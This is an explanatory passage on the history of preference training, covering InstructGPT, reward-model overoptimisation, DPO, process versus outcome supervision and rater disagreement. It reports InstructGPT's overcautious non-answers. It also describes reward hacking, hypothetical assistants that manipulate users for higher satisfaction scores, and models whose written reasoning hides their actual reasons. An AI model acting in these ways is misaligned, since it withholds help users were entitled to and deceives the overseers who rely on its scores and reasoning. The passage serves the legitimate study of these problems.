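Some of InstructGPT's faults probably came from the feedback. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that nobody can accurately predict the outcome and listed factors such as the cannonball's weight and density. Ouyang and colleagues suspect it was overcautious because they had told contractors to reward humility about uncertain facts, and the reward model extended that preference to easy questions. InstructGPT also accepted false premises, perhaps because few training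 prompts contained them. For example, it offered several theories about why people should eat socks after meditating.

The additional training was cheap next to the original training of GPT-3. For the largest model, the reinforcement learning stage took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, against 3,640 for GPT-3 itself, or about 1.6%. (One petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a machine that performs a million billion operations per second.)

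### When a higher score means a worse answer

A reward model only approximates its raters' judgements, and Stiennon and colleagues measured the effect of optimising a policy too strongly against one. They trained summarising policies with different KL penalties and had raters compare the results with human-written summaries. Moderate optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, the raters' preference fell increasingly short of the reward model's predictions, and eventually the summaries got worse as their predicted scores rose. The most heavily optimised policy wrote long, odd texts that still conveyed the rough gist of the post.

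The flaws behind this were partly visible beforehand. The 6.7-billion-parameter reward model gave a summary a lower score 97% of the time when someone had swapped the roles of the people in it. But when an edit improved a summary by making it shorter, the model scored the edited version higher less than two-thirds of the time, while people preferred it about three-quarters of the time. The smaller reward model usually gave a higher score to a summary with "What should I do?" added at the end, even on a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice. The larger model mostly avoided this mistake, but it scored a post's title above the same title written twice only 58% of the time, compared with 85% for the smaller model.

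Collecting enough human judgements to map the rise and fall precisely would be prohibitively expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human raters with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the true, or "gold", scores. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked the policy's gold score, which played no part in the optimisation.

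They did this in two ways. One was PPO, without a KL penalty in most runs. The other was best-of-N, which samples $N$ answers from an unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. For both, they measured the distance from the starting policy by the KL divergence, which is the average log ratio from the KL penalty over the policy's own answers. For best-of-N it equals $\ln N - (N-1)/N$, so 1,000 samples give a divergence of about 5.9. With $d$ as the square root of the divergence, two simple curves fitted the gold scores:

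$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods, and this $\beta$ has nothing to do with the strength of the KL penalty. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast quality improves at first, and $\beta$ sets how soon the improvement runs out. To see the shape, take best-of-N with the made-up values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$:

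| Samples | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 147 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 0.75 |

The best-of-N curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and the reinforcement learning curve at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula from data with up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted results with up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning is less reliable. It fails near the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

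### Why quality rises and then falls

Random error alone cannot produce the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise follow bell curves of equal width. A high proxy score then reflects both quality and luck, and the answer's expected gold score is half as far above average as its proxy score. More optimisation therefore still raises the expected gold score, but by less than it raises the proxy score.

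The first cause does not explain the fall by itself. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may learn to score longer answers higher without limit. At first the policy improves by writing fuller answers. Later it reaches lengths that the data never covered, where extra text makes an answer worse but still raises the proxy score. Similarly, in Pong, a reward model that had seen only beginners' play misjudged play beyond that level.

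Larger proxy reward models reduced the problem. As their size grew, $\beta$ fell smoothly for both methods, so the peak came later and was higher. In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ hardly changed with size, which suggests that larger reward models helped mainly by scoring unfamiliar answers more accurately.

More comparisons also raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Four times as much new data helped substantially, but repeating the same data four times didn't help. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues gave no explicit law for the amount of data, so a developer can't use their curves to work out how many comparisons a planned amount of training requires.

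In a comparison of only two policy sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, the larger policy gained less from the optimisation because it started out better. It did not exploit the proxy any faster, since the gold scores of both policies peaked at almost the same divergence.

Although the KL penalty is a standard part of the objective, runs with it had about the same gold score as runs without it at any given distance from the starting policy. The penalty only made the policy settle earlier. That helps a developer who cannot see the gold score, but stopping training in time would have the same effect. Gao and colleagues caution that this finding may depend heavily on their training settings.

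Collecting fresh comparisons addresses the cause more directly. If developers split a total distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds and train a new reward model for each, the formula for reinforcement learning predicts an additional gold score of $\beta d \ln k$. This assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay constant across rounds, which the researchers did not test. The predicted gain is a reason to collect comparisons in repeated batches, as Ziegler and colleagues had planned.

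The gold rater was a reward model built on the same GPT-3 architecture as the proxies, and its labels contained no random error. Real raters could make the curve better or worse. The experiment also leaves out any gap between what raters choose and what developers want. In the 2019 summarising work, for example, a reward model that matched the raters' preferences perfectly would still have rewarded copying from the source text. Stiennon and colleagues' experiment with real raters supports the curve's general shape, but the exact constants apply only to Gao and colleagues' models.

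### Direct preference optimisation

Reinforcement learning was the most cumbersome part of the method because it required up to four models at once: the policy, the fixed reference model, the reward model and the value model. The policy also had to write new answers throughout training. For the 6.7-billion-parameter summariser, this stage took about 320 GPU-days, equivalent to running one AI training processor for 320 days. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed that developers can pursue the same goal with ordinary supervised training on the comparisons.

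The derivation starts from the reward with its KL penalty, without the extra term for pretraining text. For any reward $r$, the policy that maximises this objective is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The optimal policy $\pi^*$ multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward, then divides by $Z(x)$ so that they add up to 1. It is optimal because the objective for any policy $\pi$ equals $\beta \ln Z(x)$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi^*$, and that divergence is zero only when the two are identical. Ziegler and colleagues had already used this solution to check how close PPO came to the best possible result on a known reward. The solution gives no direct way to train a policy, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer.

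Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula round to express the reward through the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $\beta \ln Z(x)$ cancels. Putting the rest into the reward model's loss gives a loss for the policy itself:

$$\text{loss} = -\ln \sigma\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

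Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has made the preferred answer 7.4 times as likely as under the reference model and the rejected one 0.37 times as likely. The logarithms are 2 and −1, so the implied rewards are 0.2 and −0.1. Their difference of 0.3 corresponds to a 57% chance that a rater prefers the first answer. Since the rater did prefer it, training widens the gap further, with an update proportional to the remaining 43%. Pairs that the policy ranks in the wrong order get larger updates. When the researchers removed this weighting, the model's text could degenerate.

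Direct preference optimisation (DPO) therefore needs no separate reward model, no value model and no new answers during training. It still needs the same comparisons, from people or, in later work, from other AI models. Rafailov and colleagues reused Stiennon and colleagues' summary comparisons and a set of 170,000 dialogues from the AI company Anthropic. Because the loss makes the same Bradley-Terry assumption, the policy will learn a bias that most raters share, just as it would from a reward model. DPO also does not use prompts without comparisons, such as the 31,000 in InstructGPT's last stage.

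In the first tests, DPO did at least as well as PPO. GPT-4, an OpenAI model used as the judge, preferred DPO's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 61% of the time and PPO's 57%. People who compared the two methods' summaries directly preferred DPO's 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither policy had trained on, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the reference summaries 36% of the time and PPO's 26%. These models had at most 6 billion parameters, and PPO's results depend a good deal on its settings, so the tests are stronger evidence that DPO is a workable substitute for PPO than that it is better.

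Rafailov and colleagues left open whether DPO also suffers from over-optimisation. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* later found that it does. Quality rises and then falls in direct methods too, although they have no separate reward model to exploit. The comparisons cover only some of the answers a policy could write, and the loss only weakly constrains the rest.

### What laboratories kept

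The models in these experiments are long out of date, but much of the method is still in use. In their 2026 survey, Liu and colleagues call a reward model followed by policy optimisation the standard framework, with PPO among the most widely adopted algorithms and DPO the best-known alternative. Nathan Lambert's online textbook, the RLHF Book, says that developers in 2026 combine three methods after pretraining. They still begin with demonstrations and use human preferences, through RLHF or related methods, mainly for style and other qualities that are hard to measure. They have also added RLVR for tasks that a program can check. Lambert notes that large companies often keep their newest research hidden, so public accounts give only a general picture of what each laboratory does.

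Reinforcement learning has also taken a growing share of the computing. Reinforcement learning for DeepSeek R1, the Chinese model that made RLVR widely known in 2025, took 147,000 GPU-hours, about 5% of the 2.8 million used to pretrain the underlying model. By 2026, according to Lambert, a single experiment on how to scale up reinforcement learning could take 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours.

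## 2022 to 2023: people mark each step of the reasoning

InstructGPT's contractors ranked whole answers, so the reward model could learn which answer was better but not which sentence made it better. In 2022 and 2023, researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI had people read a model's reasoning and mark where it first went wrong.

### The argument for judging the process

The argument for marking each step came before the experiments. Stuhlmüller and Byun made it in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), from Ought, a research organisation that was building an AI research assistant. They place AI systems on a spectrum. At one end, developers optimise a whole system for a measured final result. At the other, they split the task into steps that people understand and supervise each step directly. Stuhlmüller and Byun expect most systems to end up somewhere in between.

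People already trust some work because they understand the method, without having seen results from similar work. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to deploy correctly because they understood its plan and its modules well. Someone who wonders whether to take iron supplements can look for trials on similar people, discard the badly designed ones and combine the rest. If each step is sound, they have good reason to trust the conclusion.

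Stuhlmüller and Byun give two reasons for training AI this way. One is that the results of many important tasks come too late to learn from, or never come. Developers can't wait thirty years to score a forecast about the effects of a vaccine, but a person can judge today whether the reasoning behind it is sound. The other reason is safety. Any result that developers can measure is a proxy for what they want, and a capable enough system might find it easier to corrupt the measurement than to do the task. If people understand the role of each part of the system, and developers judge each part by how well it fills that role, training creates no incentive to corrupt the measurement. Stuhlmüller and Byun call this safety by construction.

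Stuhlmüller and Byun also admit that process supervision has a serious weakness. Developers can almost always improve a system's score on any single measure by training the whole system on it, even though the parts then stop making sense individually. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained this way had already replaced more structured ones. Experiments were therefore needed to show whether process supervision could compete, and Stuhlmüller and Byun had none to report.

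### Marking the first major mistake

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) reports the first broad comparison of the two kinds of supervision on a language task. The researchers used GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, each with a written solution and a whole-number answer that a program can check. They trained a 70-billion-parameter language model on about 7,100 of the problems and tested it on another 1,319.

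They measured two kinds of error. Final-answer error is the share of problems that the model gets wrong. Reasoning error, which the paper calls trace error, is the share of right answers reached with at least one wrong step. In one such case, the model had to work out how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice on each outing. It correctly calculated six masks a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and doubled six to get the right answer, 12. An answer matcher accepts this solution, but it would be of little use to a pupil.

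To collect step labels, the researchers showed raters a problem, the reference solution and the model's solution. Raters marked the first step with a major mistake, if they found one. A step counted as a major mistake if it stated something incorrect, or if the model would have to undo it to reach the right solution. A single mark labels every step. If a rater marks step 4 of a seven-step solution, the first three steps count as correct and the last four as incorrect.

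The researchers originally also asked raters to write a corrected step, but could not explain this task precisely enough. For example, some raters stuck too closely to the reference solution when the model had taken a different but valid approach.

Finding suitable raters was difficult even for grade-school maths. Only 21 of 91 candidates passed a test that required finding the first mistake in at least three of four solutions. Two raters marked each solution in a fifth of the training data, and four of the 21 raters agreed with the others less than 75% of the time. Uesato and colleagues discarded those four raters' work and any problems flagged as ambiguous. This removed about 20% of the data and left 1,560 solutions with 9,856 step labels. To make the most of this small set, they had collected labels only for problems where the model's most common answer was wrong.

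### Similar answers, different reasoning

Process supervision took two forms in this study. The model could imitate the human-written solutions in GSM8K, which show every step, or it could use a process reward model trained on the raters' marks. In the purest form of outcome supervision, which used neither, a model that had seen only five worked examples wrote 96 solutions to each problem, trained on the ones with the right answer, and repeated the cycle. This method, called expert iteration, is a form of reinforcement learning that needs no advantages or clipping, because the model only imitates the solutions it kept.

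Reward models can also be used to select solutions for a model to imitate. With an ORM, the researchers kept the highest-scoring of the 96 solutions. With a PRM, the model wrote 96 versions of the next step and continued from the highest-scoring one.

At test time, each model again wrote 96 solutions per problem. The system then chose an answer by majority vote or by a vote in which solutions with higher reward-model scores counted for more.

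| Training | Chooser at test time | Final-answer error | Reasoning error (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) |
| Final answers only | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) |
| Human solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) |
| Human solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% (0.5–6.5) |
| Human solutions, then final answers | ORM | 14.2% | 3.7% (0.5–6.9) |
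| Expert iteration with an ORM | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% (2.6–8.4) |
| Human solutions, then expert iteration with a PRM | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% (0.5–7.1) |
| Human solutions, then expert iteration with an ORM | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% (0.0–6.8) |

Final-answer error was similar under both kinds of supervision. Models trained only on final answers came within two percentage points of models that imitated human solutions, although a final answer is one to four tokens long and a written solution is hundreds. Outcome supervision was a much better choice for a developer who needs only right answers.

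Reasoning error differed far more. The best model trained only on final answers had a reasoning error of 12.4%, compared with 3.8% for the model that learned from human solutions and then from the PRM. But final-answer training did little harm to a model that had first imitated human solutions. That model's reasoning error was 3.7% when an ORM chose among its answers. Much of the difference therefore came from the human solutions, and the raters' marks contributed less.

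The ranges in the table are wide because raters often disagreed. Two raters checked about 200 right-answer solutions from each model. The lower figure counts a solution as flawed only if both raters found a mistake, and the higher figure counts it if either did. The fair comparison is between figures that use the same rule, even though the ranges for 12.4% and 3.8% overlap. Final-answer training looks worse under either rule, but the size of the gap is very uncertain. If both raters must agree, its error rate is 2.1% against 0.5%, or about four flawed solutions against one. If one rater is enough, it is 22.8% against 7.1%, or about 46 against 14.

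Two raters agreed 87% of the time on whether the whole of a solution with a right answer was sound. Raters approved most solutions, so chance alone would produce agreement of about 80%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.34. On the training data, after the unreliable raters were removed, raters agreed on the first mistake 92% of the time. Uesato and colleagues explain that a wrong answer usually follows from a fairly obvious mistake, while a flaw behind a right answer can be subtle. Human marks are therefore least reliable when flawed reasoning leads to a right answer, which an answer matcher cannot catch.

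Better reasoning also made it easier to tell when an answer was likely to be wrong. When the model that imitated human solutions could skip the 30% of questions with the lowest PRM scores, its final-answer error on the rest fell from 14.1% to 2.7%, roughly a fivefold reduction. The model trained only on final answers had about a threefold reduction. On harder problems from another dataset, however, every model got 60% to 70% wrong, and the kind of supervision made no noticeable difference.

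### An ORM that partly learned to judge steps

The most surprising result was that the ORM, trained without any human marks, often agreed with human judgements of individual steps. It was trained on 96 sampled solutions per problem, about 680,000 in total, to predict after each step whether the solution would end in the right answer. On a separate set of solutions that raters had marked, its predictions matched the raters' step labels 85% of the time, but matched the final-answer labels, the kind it was trained on, only 77% of the time.

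Uesato and colleagues suggest that the ORM learned to notice steps that look wrong because this is easier than solving the problem itself, which it would have to do to predict reliably whether an answer is right. The reasoning errors support this explanation. For the model that imitated human solutions, choosing solutions with an ORM instead of by majority vote cut reasoning error from 11.4% to 4.4%. That measure counts only solutions with right answers, so the ORM must have been responding to something in the steps. For the model without human solutions, using an ORM in training as well cut reasoning error from 12.4% to 5.5%.

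This probably depends on the subject. In maths, a wrong step seldom leads to a right answer, so a right answer is good evidence that the steps were right. In other work, bad behaviour can improve the measured result. An assistant might, for example, manipulate its users into reporting more satisfaction, and an ORM trained on those reports would learn to score manipulation highly.

The finding also makes the two kinds of reward model harder to compare. Because 1,560 solutions were too few to train a PRM from scratch, the researchers started it as a copy of the ORM. The difference between 14.8% and 14.1% final-answer error therefore shows how much a few thousand human labels added to an ORM that could already judge steps fairly well.

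### 800,000 step labels

OpenAI's researchers collected far more labels and moved to harder problems. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues used MATH, a dataset of competition-style problems whose final answers a program can check. A model based on GPT-4, which had not yet gone through RLHF, wrote the solutions with one step per line. Raters gave each step one of three labels:

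- **Positive:** the step is correct, reasonable, easy to verify and makes progress towards the solution.
- **Neutral:** the step is correct, reasonable and easy to verify but makes no progress.
- **Negative:** anything else.

The instructions told raters to reject any step they would need pencil and paper to check, even if it was correct, because the model had not explained it well enough. Raters could approve a sensible idea that later did not help solve the problem, but not a false statement. They saw the correct final answer, which could help them notice their own misunderstandings, but not a reference solution, because it might have biased them towards one method.

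One solution in the published data is an attempt to find the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000. The first two steps restate the task and suggest factorising both numbers, and the rater marked them neutral. The third step gives 200,000 as $2^5 \times 10^4$, which is 320,000, and the rater marked it negative. The rater did not label the remaining 13 steps.

Lightman and colleagues stopped labelling each solution at its first error partly to make the comparison with outcome supervision fairer. For a correct solution, both kinds of supervision then show that every step is right. For an incorrect one, both show that there is a mistake, but process supervision also shows where the first one is. Without an answer key, both take a rater about the same amount of work, because checking whether a solution is correct already requires looking for its first mistake.

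Early in the project, raters compared several possible versions of each step and could write their own if all of them were bad. This was slow and repetitive, and the solutions often continued without making progress. This method produced only about 5% of the final dataset. For the rest, raters worked through complete solutions that the model had already written.

To qualify for this main phase, raters had to agree with the researchers' labels on at least 75% of 30 screening questions. The researchers then mixed 10 to 20 control problems into each round of labelling and removed raters whose work got worse. In total they collected 1,085,590 step labels on 101,599 solutions. After they discarded quality checks and unfinished work, about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions remained, which gave the dataset its name, PRM800K.

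### Choosing solutions that fool the reward model

A rater's time is mostly wasted on a solution with an obvious mistake, because the PRM can already detect it. Lightman and colleagues therefore selected solutions that the current PRM scored highly but that ended in a wrong answer. Unless the answer matcher had made an error, the PRM must have scored at least one step wrongly in each. Over ten rounds, raters located the mistakes, and the researchers retrained the PRM on all the labels so far and used it to select new solutions of the same kind.

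Christiano and colleagues had tried something similar in 2017, but they relied on disagreement between reward models, which can all make the same mistake. The answer key in MATH gave more direct evidence of error.

As a result, only 13% of the solutions in the main phase reached the right answer, although 74% of the labelled steps were correct. The researchers tested this way of choosing solutions in a separate experiment, where a large PRM supplied the labels instead of people and all the solutions were chosen in a single pass. They estimated that random selection would need about 2.6 times as many labels to get the same result. When they retrained the selecting model between rounds, as they had with human raters, training became unstable and the results were no better. The human data collection was too expensive to repeat without the selection, so nobody measured how many labels the selection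 saved there.

The method also requires a way to check whether an answer is wrong. Process supervision should be most useful where no answer key exists, but there developers would have to find the deceptive solutions another way.

### Turning step scores into one score

The PRM learned to predict the rater's label at the end of each step. To compare whole solutions, Lightman and colleagues multiplied the probabilities that the individual steps were correct. Suppose a four-step solution has step probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.60 and 0.95:

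$$0.99 \times 0.98 \times 0.60 \times 0.95 \approx 0.55$$

The third step accounts for nearly all of the doubt. Because labelling stopped at the first error, the PRM was trained only on steps that followed correct ones. Each probability is therefore best read as the chance that a step is correct if all earlier steps are, so multiplying the probabilities gives the chance that the whole solution is correct.

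Multiplying the step probabilities slightly favours short solutions. Thirty steps at 0.98 each also give about 0.55, although no single step looks doubtful. Using the lowest step probability instead would give 0.60 in the first example and 0.98 in the second. With neutral steps counted as correct, multiplying solved 78.2% of the test problems and taking the minimum solved 77.6%, so the choice made little difference in practice.

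The ORM trained on 100 randomly sampled solutions per problem, many times more solutions than PRM800K contains, and an answer matcher labelled them. The ORM learned to predict at every token whether the final answer would be correct, and its prediction at the last token was the solution's score.

### The PRM chose better answers

For each of 500 test problems, the GPT-4-based model wrote up to 1,860 solutions. Each reward model picked the solution it scored highest, and a program checked the final answer. Lightman and colleagues report that the PRM's choices were correct for 78.2% of the problems and the ORM's for 72.4%, a difference of 29 problems. Taking the most common answer gave the correct result for 69.6%.

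Some test problems might have appeared in the models' training text, so the researchers also used exam questions published after that text was collected. These came from Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American high-school students take for college credit, and from the AMC 10 and 12 maths competitions. For each of these questions, the reward models chose among 100 solutions.

| Exam | Questions | PRM | ORM | Majority vote |
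|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

The PRM scored highest on every exam, while the ORM did worse than majority voting on all three AP exams. Some exams had as few as 45 questions, so the individual scores are rough, but the overall pattern matches the main test.

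The PRM's lead on MATH grew as the number of solutions increased. A larger pool contains more correct solutions but also more wrong ones that look convincing. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the ORM's success rate fell slightly as the pool grew, while the PRM's did not. The ORM's decline is the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues had measured.

Language models now solve nearly all of GSM8K and MATH, so these scores do not measure current abilities. The comparison between kinds of supervision is still informative, but Lightman and colleagues tested only how well a reward model selects among finished answers. They never used the PRM in reinforcement learning, so the model that wrote the solutions could not learn what the PRM would wrongly accept.

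### A large PRM in place of people

The main result does not establish why the PRM did better, because the two reward models were trained on different solutions, and the PRM's were chosen for their difficulty. The ORM had also been trained on solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, which the answer matcher had marked as correct.

To separate these effects, Lightman and colleagues trained small reward models on identical sets of solutions and varied only the labels. The small models had received about 1/200 of GPT-4's pretraining computing. Human labels for all these runs would have cost too much, so the large PRM from the main experiment took the raters' place. It marked a step as wrong if it gave more than a 20% probability to a negative label. The researchers compared three kinds of label:

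| Label | Source | Reveals the location of the first mistake | Rejects right answers with bad reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step labels | Large PRM | Yes | Yes |
| One label per solution | Large PRM | No | Yes |
| One label per solution | Answer matcher | No | No |

Step labels gave the best results at every dataset size, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem. Whole-solution labels from the large PRM came next, and the answer matcher came last. The PRM therefore did better for at least two reasons. Its training labels ruled out solutions that reached the right answer by luck, and they also showed where each mistake was.

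The location of an error matters most on hard problems. If nearly every attempt at a problem fails, the label "wrong" adds little information. Given a failed 20-step solution, an ORM needs many other examples to learn which step was at fault, whereas a PRM might learn from one label that the first 11 steps were correct and the twelfth was not.

This is the study's cleanest evidence, but all the labels came from a large model rather than from people. A large model applies its own standard more consistently than a group of raters would, and a small model of a similar design may learn that standard more easily. The experiment shows that accurate step labels are more useful than accurate whole-solution labels for this purpose, but not how much of the advantage would remain with the kind of disagreement that Uesato and colleagues found among their raters.

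### Why the two studies seem to conflict

DeepMind's researchers found that process and outcome supervision led to similar final answers, while OpenAI's found a clear advantage for process supervision. The most comparable results are those in which a reward model chose among solutions from a model that was not trained against it:

| | Uesato and colleagues | Lightman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
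| Problems | Grade-school maths | Competition-style maths |
| Solutions with step labels | 1,560 | About 75,000 |
| Step labels | 9,856 | About 800,000 |
| Solutions to choose from | 96 | Up to 1,860 |
| Final-answer error with an ORM | 14.8% | 27.6% |
| Final-answer error with a PRM | 14.1% | 21.8% |

Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the amount of data. In their small-scale experiment, step labels worked better when the number of solutions was equal, and a small number of solutions with step labels worked about as well as a large number with outcome labels. The DeepMind study had found the latter too, with 1,560 marked solutions for the PRM and hundreds of thousands of automatically labelled ones for the ORM. OpenAI had about 80 times as many step labels as DeepMind, enough for the advantage to appear even against a much larger set of outcome labels.

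This explanation is plausible, but the studies also differed in their models, the difficulty of their problems and the number of solutions they chose from, and no experiment varied these one at a time. Easy problems leave less room for step labels to help, because an ORM can learn a lot about steps from final answers alone. Despite their different headline results, both studies found that outcome labels take little human effort to collect and are surprisingly effective, but work less well when the reasoning itself has to be right.

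A later theoretical result bears on how fundamental the advantage is. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* proves that a learner who sees only the total reward for each solution can recover the rewards of its steps. For solutions of $H$ steps and a dataset of $n$ solutions, the error in estimating how good a new policy is grows at most in proportion to

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \ln(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

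Here $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of reward functions under consideration, and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. $C$ measures coverage and is large if the new policy often takes steps that are rare in the data. If solutions become twice as long, a developer needs eight times as many of them to keep the bound constant. This is a steep increase, but not the exponential growth researchers had feared.

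The theorem assumes that the total is the sum of the true step rewards. An answer matcher breaks this assumption when it gives full marks to a lucky answer, such as the fraction sum with its cancelled digits, and more data of the same kind will not correct the error. The theorem therefore suggests that a model can learn to locate mistakes from enough outcome labels, but it does not help with bad reasoning that reliably produces right answers.

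It is also unclear how well the OpenAI result carries over to other subjects. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, confirmed that PRMs beat ORMs in maths when trained on PRM800K. But across 14 subjects, including law, an ordinary PRM did only about as well as an ordinary ORM. Among reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, those that judged the whole solution did better than those that judged each step.

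A language model labelled the steps in these subjects because expert labels would have been expensive, so poor labels may be part of the problem. But Lee and colleagues also point out that step-by-step scoring itself accumulates errors. If a PRM correctly approves 98% of sound steps, and its errors are independent, it will approve every step of a sound 10-step solution 82% of the time, but of a sound 50-step solution only 36% of the time. Stopping at the first mistake is also a problem when models correct their own mistakes, since the PRM may reject a solution that ends up sound. Other researchers have replaced the raters by sampling many continuations from each step and counting how many reach the right answer, which makes step labels cheaper but introduces other errors.

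### Is process supervision "inherently safer"?

Lightman and colleagues call process supervision "inherently safer" because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse, instead of using results as a proxy for good behaviour. They also expect it to make a model's reasoning easier to understand. *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (OpenAI, 2023) adds that the method has a negative alignment tax, at least in maths. The method thought to be safer also performed better, so developers would not have to give up performance to use it.

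The experiments counted right answers to maths and science questions and did not test safety. As a commenter pointed out in the LessWrong discussion of OpenAI's announcement, the connection to safety is only an analogy. The negative alignment tax is only half established, because process supervision performed better on these tests but nobody had shown that it produced a safer model. The DeepMind study came closer to testing safety by measuring flawed reasoning behind correct answers, though its problems gave the model no opportunity to behave dangerously.

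The better argument for safety concerns incentives. Uesato and colleagues imagine an assistant trained to increase its users' total satisfaction. It could earn more reward by gradually shifting people towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If raters instead judge each action on its own merits, the assistant might still change its users' preferences, but the actions that did so would earn no extra reward for the higher satisfaction that followed.

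This protection depends on the training algorithm as well as the labels. When DeepMind trained with a process reward model (PRM), it treated each step as a separate episode, so a step was not rewarded for making later steps look better. A policy trained to increase the product of all the step scores would be rewarded for this, even with the same human labels.

A PRM is also a proxy, and Lightman and colleagues show several wrong solutions that theirs scored highly. In one problem, Alice moves a random ball from her bag to Bob's, Bob moves a random ball back, and the task is to find the probability that the bags end up with the same contents. The wrong solution does not account for Bob having two balls of the colour Alice gave him, so it arrives at 1/6 instead of 1/3. Selecting among 1,860 solutions did not exploit such weaknesses enough to lower the PRM's success rate. Long reinforcement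 learning would be much more likely to exploit them, but neither study tried it. DeepMind's expert iteration ran for only five rounds.

Uesato and colleagues caution that most of a model's reasoning happens inside the neural network and that the steps it writes need not represent that reasoning, especially where the model might have reason to deceive. Researchers later worried that rewarding the content of a model's private reasoning could teach it to write reasoning that looks acceptable but hides its actual reasons. The written reasoning would then be less useful for detecting bad behaviour.

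Raters can only judge steps they understand. A program can optimise a computer chip's layout for measured power use and area, but a person would need expert knowledge to approve each design decision. Uesato and colleagues conclude that outcome supervision suits tasks with a reliable and complete measure of success, and that process supervision suits most others. But qualified raters are scarce for many of those other tasks, such as writing proofs that only experts can grade.

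## 2022 to 2026: how often human raters disagree and err

The raters who marked maths solutions had a correct final answer to compare with, but most preference comparisons have no equivalent. Nobody can look up which of two condolence letters is better, so researchers usually judge preference labels by how often raters agree with one another.

When Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT, the contractors who supplied the comparisons agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A separate group that supplied no training data agreed 77.3% of the time, although it had not taken the screening test. Close knowledge of the project does not seem to help much either, since OpenAI's own researchers agreed with each other about 73% of the time in Stiennon and colleagues' work on summaries. *TaP* (2025), which describes a way to generate preference data automatically, reports nearly 80% agreement among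 people on 300 samples, compared with a usual range of 60% to 75%.

People also disagree with themselves. In an experiment described in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of chatbot answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, so they did not have to guess what the user wanted. Ten of them repeated 75 comparisons three days later, without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. The figure was 73.9% where they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. The sample was small, and a move to "about the same" counted as a change, so outright reversals may have been rarer.

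### What 72.6% agreement implies

Suppose that all pairs are equally hard and that each rater independently picks the more common answer with probability $p$. Two raters agree if both pick it or if neither does:

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.726, \qquad p \approx 0.84$$

Each rater would then side with the common answer about 84% of the time.

In reality some pairs are much harder than others. If all raters gave the same answer on 45% of the pairs and tossed a coin on the rest, two raters would also agree about 72.6% of the time, but the coin-toss pairs would have no common answer. As long as raters err independently, the average $p$ is between 73% and 84% for any mixture of easy and hard pairs that gives this rate of agreement.

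Raters do not err independently. InstructGPT's contractors read the same instructions and asked questions in the same chat room, and people share many habits of reading. Two raters who always pick the longer answer will agree every time, whichever answer is better. Raters can therefore agree often and still be wrong.

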